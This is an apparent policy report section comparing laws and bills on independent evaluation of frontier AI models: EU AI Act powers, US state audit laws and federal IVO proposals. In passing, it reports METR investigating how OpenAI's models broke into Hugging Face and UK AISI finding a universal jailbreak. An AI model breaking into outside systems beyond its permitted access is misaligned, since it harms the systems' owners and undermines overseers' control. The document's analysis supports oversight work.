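For released models, the code also requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too. Companies must publish the criteria they use to assess applications, so academics can apply without an invitation. This is an improvement on free credits for the public product, but the company still decides which evaluators get access and how many are enough.

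Companies may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. This amounts to a safe harbour against lawsuits and account bans. Evaluators keep the protection as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. By contrast, the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require its written approval for publication and set no time limit.

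The protection appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected, so it may not cover someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted on the website ai-for-less-suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for outside testing. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The big Chinese developers were also absent from the list that year.

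A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to comply with Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could in principle consist entirely of internal tests. The Commission may ask it more questions, because there is no agreed text to check the company's methods against.

Signing the code is a poor guide to how open a company is about outside testing. Meta named its outside testers for Muse Spark, whereas xAI and Mistral, which had both promised outside evaluation, had named none for their flagship models by June 2026. Neither company necessarily broke the code, since each may have used an exception or told the AI Office about evaluators it hasn't named publicly.

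The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. However, a signatory that ignored the code's rule on outside evaluators would lose its easiest way of showing compliance with Article 55. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission would normally start by requesting documents. Its *Article 91* page sets out the power to request a company's records on a model and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information.

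Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model, and the company must provide it. This power is for investigating particular cases, and a company doesn't have to submit each new model for testing or wait for approval before a release.

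*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the European Commission can request, including access to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and make the company switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR employee-like access, but the Commission could demand as much from any company the Act covers, provided that the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

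The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. The company may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. But METR and Apollo Research have both worked under contract with several developers, so the Commission may sometimes have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and those with the fewest ties to the industry.

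An evaluator appointed under Article 92 works for the Commission and has to keep the company's secrets. The Commission can therefore have a private expert evaluate a model without the public getting an independent report on it.

### Fines and enforcement so far

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if a company ignores a request for information or breaches Article 55. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

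In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market, which might worry a company more than a fine. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears, at first sight, to have infringed the Act.

The Commission's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, and the detailed rules on access followed eight days later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine on a model developer. It is new to this role and has had the power for only four months, and it may have sent requests for information without publicising them.

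Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the law, because access to a model's weights is of little use to a regulator without staff who know how to use them. The drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and urged the Commission to make its recruitment more like UK AISI's, with higher pay and faster hiring.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the rules for frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to the power to evaluate models.

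The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can still use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it fully doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT rather than the models inside them. Where the same company makes both the system and the model, the AI Office can now order access to the system, appoint outside experts and auditors, and inspect the company's premises in the EU. Most frontier developers do much of their work in the United States, which will limit the usefulness of inspections. None of the changes lets a private evaluator demand access. The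 Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but does not specify an amount.

### Researchers have a right to platform data, but not to models

EU law already gives some outside researchers a right of access in a related field. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU or what the platform does about them, and they must publish the results free of charge.

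A national regulator vets the researchers and then requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't choose the researchers. This system, which covers internal data, opened in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

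The AI Act contains no equivalent right. A university team that wants to test a helpful-only model can apply under the code if the company has signed it, but the team can't ask a regulator to overrule a refusal.

The Digital Services Act might help a little if the Commission classed a chatbot as a very large search engine, which the Omnibus provides for. Researchers could then apply for data about the service, such as how often it gives users dangerous advice. But Article 40 of the Act gives them a right to data, which is unlikely to include running tests on an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

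## State laws in the United States: disclosure, audits and testing

American states require less of AI companies than the European Union does. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a company to let a private evaluator test one. The Illinois law goes furthest, requiring large developers from 2028 to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. A proposal in Massachusetts would also give outside evaluators access to the models.

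| Measure | Status | What a large developer must do about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclose how it uses them |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Disclose how it uses them |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits start in 2028 | Hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Not enacted | Hire a compliance auditor every year and model evaluators at least every 120 days |
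| California AB 1 | Introduced in December 2026 | Accept evaluators who work inside the company |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

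A company can comply with SB 53 without giving any outsider access, because it can report that it involved nobody. This is close to the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part. Unlike those commitments, SB 53 makes a company follow its own published framework. A company that writes "outside experts will test every new model for biological risks" therefore creates a legal duty for itself. It would promise very little by writing "we consult outsiders where appropriate," so the law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The law still forces companies to give some answer about outside involvement, whereas xAI disclosed nothing about outside testing of Grok 4.1.

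*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part so far, because officials receive incident reports and can read what companies publish, but SB 53 gives them no auditor's report to compare these with. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

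According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York initially passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks in which the industry had a lot of influence. The amended law still requires developers to disclose the role of third parties. A New York developer must therefore tell the public what it does about catastrophic risk, but doesn't have to hire an auditor to check whether what it says is true.

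The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The laws still differ on some points, such as the deadline for developers to report a serious incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The main difference for outside scrutiny is the Illinois audit.

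### Voluntary verification

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

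The two laws require less than they seem to. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. The law's author calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) described it as a framework for organisations that can test frontier models before release, and an IVO could do so if a company invited it. A covered AI audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a model can do, such as METR's time-horizon measurements, would apparently fall outside the register.

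SB 813 gives companies one reason to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit followed a standard identified under the law, although this doesn't decide the case. A company that wants this protection may look for the least demanding audit that qualifies. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would create a separate Californian regime before national and international standards were ready.

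California is thus preparing a supply of auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. Virginia is more cautious, as its SB 384 provides for a study of verification organisations but does not itself give auditors any access.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Technology groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature.

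Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 threshold, so a company can't stay under it by splitting training into stages.

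From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets this definition if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check those, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

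The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. For example, if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor, though OpenAI perhaps could. The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

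The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for trade secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to check a complicated analysis or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

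The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

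The company sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access to the report itself, the Act again allows redactions. They could therefore end up in the same position as the British parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, which would at least preserve the evidence for a later lawsuit.

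In Illinois, a company that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and trivial for Google. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The embarrassment of skipping a compulsory audit would probably deter a large developer more than the Illinois penalty.

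All of these provisions have the same wording in the engrossed bill, which the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly passed, and the enrolled bill, which went to the governor. Unlike New York, Illinois therefore didn't weaken its audit requirement late in the process.

### An auditor asks to test an unreleased model

Whether an Illinois auditor could demand to run tests on a model is less clear. Suppose that a developer has been using an unreleased model internally for two months. Its safety framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before extensive internal use, and to add security measures if the score is above 60%. The company's records show a score of 45%. The auditor asks for a helpful-only version of the model to run some tests of its own. (The figures are invented.)

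Several parts of the Act support the request. The auditor can ask for the model even though it is unreleased, because the framework must cover risks from internal use and the auditor has to check whether the company followed the framework. The phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" is broad, and the examples that follow it are expressly not a complete list. Giving the auditor the model also would not count as releasing it, because the Act's definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for research, development or evaluation. The access therefore would not trigger the public report that a new model requires.

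The auditor's best argument for testing the model is the ban on false statements, which the audit covers because it is in Section 10. If the company has said publicly that the model gives little help with biological weapons, the auditor may need to test the model to check this.

But the company can fairly respond that the ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor can judge whether a statement meets that standard from the evidence the company had at the time, without producing new evidence.

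The rest of the wording also favours the company. The auditor is entitled to what it needs for its duties under the audit provision, which are to report on compliance and internal controls. Test logs, score sheets and interviews can show whether the company ran its test on time and acted on the result. The Act defines "frontier model" but doesn't use the term in the provision on the auditor's access. The security measures it lists, such as reading on the premises and limits on copying, suit documents much better than software.

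The Act also doesn't specify who would provide the computing power for an auditor's tests, which can be expensive. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to Albergotti. If the Illinois legislature had expected auditors to do this kind of work, it would probably have addressed the cost.

The company could therefore probably refuse. The auditor would have a stronger case for a narrower request, such as watching while the company repeats part of its own test. Checking whether the 45% in the records is accurate is a normal part of an audit, and the company would keep control of the model. But whether the company would have to agree even to this depends on how a court would read "reasonably necessary", and no company has to hire an auditor before 2028.

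If the company refused both requests, the auditor could not sue, because the Act creates no private right of action. The auditor could describe the refusal in its report, which must explain the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The attorney general could then argue that the company had failed to obtain the audit that the law requires. A developer could also promise in its framework to let auditors test its models, and it would then have to keep that promise.

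### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts Senate has proposed outside evaluation, which the Illinois law leaves out. On 23 July, the Senate announced that it had passed a large package that also deals with housing and cryptocurrency kiosks (*Economic Development Bill*, 2026). The evaluation proposal comes from an amendment by Senator Rush, printed as *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

The amendment imposes two duties. One is an annual compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois text. The other requires a large developer to have independent evaluators assess its models for every category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The rule on the auditor's access is nearly identical to the one in Illinois. The evaluator's rule begins the same way but adds access to the developer's "most capable frontier models". The drafters evidently thought that a right to "materials" might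 not include the models. Their wording doesn't bind an Illinois court, but it is another reason to doubt that the auditor in the example would succeed.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company do what Section 10 requires? | How great is each catastrophic risk from the company's models? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials and the most capable models |
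| Questions to the company | Not mentioned | The company must give reasonable answers |
| Who publishes the report | The company | The evaluator |

The evaluators would also review the company's risk report, which the company would have to update at least every 180 days. They would say whether they disagreed with any of its claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. The check on redactions would be useful in a case like METR's November report on Anthropic, where readers had no independent assessment of what the company had removed. The evaluators would also assess how far the models could automate AI research.

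Evaluators must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, wording close to that of the EU's code of practice. The developer may still pay them market rates unless the state has arranged another source of money. The attorney general would have to set standards for evaluators within a year, look into licensing them and, if the legislature provides the funds, arrange public or pooled funding. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on how often they find real problems. Ratings could make lenient evaluators less attractive to developers, although they would also take developers' feedback into account.

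The proposal doesn't specify a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought or a minimum number of days. An evaluator could argue that these are "reasonably necessary", but the company could disagree. "Most capable" seems to include unreleased models, since the phrase isn't limited to models on the market and the risk reports must cover much stronger models in internal use. But the evaluation schedule isn't tied to releases. If a company finished an evaluation on 1 March and launched a new model a week later, the next evaluation might not be due until 29 June, by which time the public would have had the model for almost four months. The evaluators could not delay the launch in any case.

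Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Information. In August OpenAI urged the legislature to copy Illinois instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* also presents Anthropic as the exception among large technology companies. Anthropic would probably have less to change than Google, because it already gives METR continuing access. OpenAI's position makes commercial sense, since an annual check of records is cheaper than at least three rounds of model evaluation a year and less likely to produce an alarming headline.

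In early September a conference committee, which settles differences between the two chambers, still had to decide whether the proposal would stay in the package. If the package hasn't passed when the legislature's current term ends on 5 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill. CSIS notes that the strictest state proposals on frontier models have failed while more moderate ones have become law, which suggests that the Illinois approach has the better chance.

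### One model, two different findings

An audit and an evaluation can reach opposite conclusions about the same company and both be right. Suppose the company in the example above measured biological risk with a multiple-choice quiz about pathogens, but the quiz mostly tested general microbiology.

An Illinois auditor reviews the records. The company ran the quiz before extensive internal use, correctly recorded the score of 45% and saw that it was below the 60% threshold. The framework required no further security measures, and the company took none. The auditor reports that the company has substantially complied.

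A Massachusetts evaluator gets access to the model and asks people with no biology training to plan a dangerous experiment with its help. The model corrects their mistakes and suggests substitutes for materials they can't obtain. The evaluator reports a serious risk that the quiz had missed.

The auditor made no mistake, because the company kept its promise, even though the promise was a poor one. The Illinois Act leaves the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the company. An auditor with the right expertise might notice that the quiz was weak and recommend a better one, but the Act requires only recommendations on how to improve compliance.

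Conversely, a company with a fairly harmless model may fail part of its audit because it forgot a test that its framework promised, even though an evaluator would find little to worry about in the model. The audit would still be useful, because the company may later forget a test on a dangerous model.

### California's next step

California may soon go further than either state. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* (2026) as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the same as in the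 EU, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk.

The bill would legally require the arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted voluntarily. Evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models and watch how staff respond to a warning, which neither an annual audit nor a periodic evaluation guarantees. As with OpenAI's pilots, the effect would depend largely on who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can limit their access and what they may publish.

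AB 1 has better prospects than most ambitious state bills. According to Mowshowitz, the Assembly speaker is a co-author, the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, and the bill follows recommendations from a recent report by Governor Gavin Newsom's administration. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, but his term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1. A draft bill in Congress could block some of California's plans before they take effect. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

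## Bills before the US Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but by early December 2026 several members had written bills that would subject such models to outside examination. The bills differ mainly on whether a private organisation or the government should examine them, and on whether a company must wait for the result before releasing a model.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The table compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from three House members, an older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The FRONTIER Act column gives the rules for the biggest companies.

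| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines? | A private IVO | A private IVO | Government evaluators inside the company | The Energy Department | Private evaluators |
| Who licenses and pays them? | Commerce Department licenses, company hires | Unclear | Government staff | Government staff | No licence, payment unclear |
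| Can they test the model? | Probably | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Before release? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, and before internal use | Company must join the programme first | Unclear |
| Who sees the result? | Commerce Department in full, public with redactions | Unclear | At least the government | Government and developer | Unclear |
| What can follow a bad result? | Corrective action or an emergency order | No approval to release | Commerce Department can block the model | Nothing automatic | Government can ask a court to block the model |
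| Stronger state laws | Blocks new ones on three subjects | Survive | Survive | No express override | Overrides some |
| Stage | In the House since July 2026 | In the Senate since 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft | In the Senate since September 2025 | Never introduced |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan first published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, and would have required frontier developers to obtain a third-party audit. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The override had already caused Trahan trouble before the draft came out, according to Roll Call (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed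 the draft within hours. The legal research group LawAI thought that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

The July bill fits that description fairly closely. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It leaves out the sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research and limits the override to three subjects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that now comes with "a big stick", meaning the power to stop a dangerous model.

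The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, have a compliance audit every year |
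| Very large | Over 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so one that builds powerful models without selling much can stay in a lower tier. For example, a developer could spend $20 billion over three years on a model that it used only in-house, earn $4 billion in the same period, and never need an IVO. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

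### The annual audit and the continuing assessment

The compliance audit for large developers closely follows the one in Illinois, including the rules on the auditor's independence and the redacted public report. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework.

An IVO has to judge whether the framework, and everything the company does under it, is adequate. If a framework promised only a weak quiz about pathogens, an auditor could pass the company for running it, but an IVO could report that the quiz was inadequate and recommend a better test. The IVO's assessment also covers risks from models the company uses only internally.

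The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Taken literally, this test compares expected values. Suppose, for illustration, that a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $150 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk of this kind from a 3% risk, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model. A high-risk model can also pass if its benefits are large enough, even if those benefits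 go mostly to the company and its customers while everyone else shares the danger. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this, but IVOs could still disagree about whether a model exceeded the limit.

The reporting rules are better. At least every six months, an IVO must send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get the text softened afterwards. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.

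The public gets a redacted copy, but the Commerce Department and the attorney general can see the full report and the evidence behind it. If officials think the company has removed too much, the department can review the redactions. No government agency received the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, but these rules would have given both offices access to it.

### Could an IVO test the model?

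Section 5(e) of the bill requires a very large developer to give its IVO timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. The word "systems" gives an IVO a much stronger claim to run a model than Illinois auditors have, since Illinois grants them "materials", which leaves serious doubt about whether they can run one. An organisation applying for a licence must also describe the benchmarks and methods it will use, and it can lose the licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected. Both rules suggest that IVOs are expected to do more than read files.

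An IVO could probably insist on running tests, though a company could object that the bill defines an assessment as a review of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and doesn't list testing the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes the access as covering "unredacted materials, records, and assessments", without mentioning systems. But a court would give the bill's own words more weight than the summary.

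It is less clear whether the IVO could insist on a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought or activations. It would have to show that it reasonably needed them. The Commerce Department could settle much of this in advance in the regulations it must issue on the minimum requirements for an assessment.

A company could impose security measures on the IVO, but only "narrowly tailored" ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limits on its access. If a company wrongly refused access, the IVO could refer the matter to the attorney general, who could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. A year-long refusal could cost up to $365 million, whereas a repeat violation in Illinois costs at most $3 million.

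None of this has to happen before a release, and the company doesn't need anyone's approval to launch. If an IVO reported on 1 March and the company launched a new model two weeks later, the next regular report might not be due until 1 September. Before then, the IVO would have to report within seven days if it concluded that the new model had made its last favourable finding invalid, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time.

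### How an IVO gets and loses a licence

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan that covers:

- its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and how it will keep them up to date;
- how it will recommend corrective action and check that the company has taken it;
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors.

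The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

Independence will be hard to define, because each very large developer chooses its own IVO and presumably pays it. Perhaps half a dozen companies would qualify as very large, so an IVO might get most of its income from two or three clients. An organisation that worked mainly as an IVO could not follow FAR.AI's rule of taking no more than a tenth of its revenue from developers. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources, but it does not cap revenue from developers, and Section 5 does not stop a company from replacing an IVO after a critical report. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on whether IVOs were independent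 in practice.

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a material change compromised its independence;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it failed in its duties under Section 5;
- models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection.

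An IVO can escape the last of these only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company failed to carry it out. This is the most promising idea in the bill, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to leave awkward doubts out of its report, whereas an IVO would risk its licence by doing so. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, praised the bill for this reason. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

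The market may not be very competitive, since METR had to decline to test GPT-5.5 for lack of capacity. An official would also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two IVOs were qualified. Yet the bill relies heavily on the threat of revocation to keep IVOs careful, because it protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was merely careless would not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, because an organisation the size of METR couldn't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster.

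The assessments would also take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If on 1 December the under secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to retain an IVO, 21 months after the law passed. The compliance audits would begin within a year.

### Stopping a dangerous model

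An IVO that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary, but not the IVO, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional order lasts 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days, requires written findings, and can be renewed only on a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

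The bill would also limit the government. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the process the bill sets out. When the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave the company no comparable hearing. Officials might still avoid the bill's process by relying on other grounds, such as ordinary export controls, but they would have to explain why those grounds applied.

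### Trahan's revised version

By early December, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The bill still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it remains the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress.

The new version removes the feature that safety advocates disliked most, but Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, has not formally joined it. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. Obernolte has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which may explain his absence.

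### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the approval system, and IVOs would examine the models.

This is the reverse of the FRONTIER Act, under which a company can launch a model unless the government shows that it is imminently dangerous. It would also give an evaluator's findings much more force. When UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI released the model before the institute could properly test the fix. A regulator with licensing power could have told OpenAI to wait for that test.

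An administration could use the same power to delay a company it disliked, and a slow regulator could hold back useful products or security fixes. Requiring approval before release also does not, by itself, restrict a model that its developer is already using internally.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law that requires "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" everywhere, calling them one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim and colleagues mention embedded evaluators only in connection with the SAFE AI Act, so it is unclear how far Schiff's own bill would go toward requiring them.

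### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Beyer says they are still seeking comments from experts and safety leaders (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

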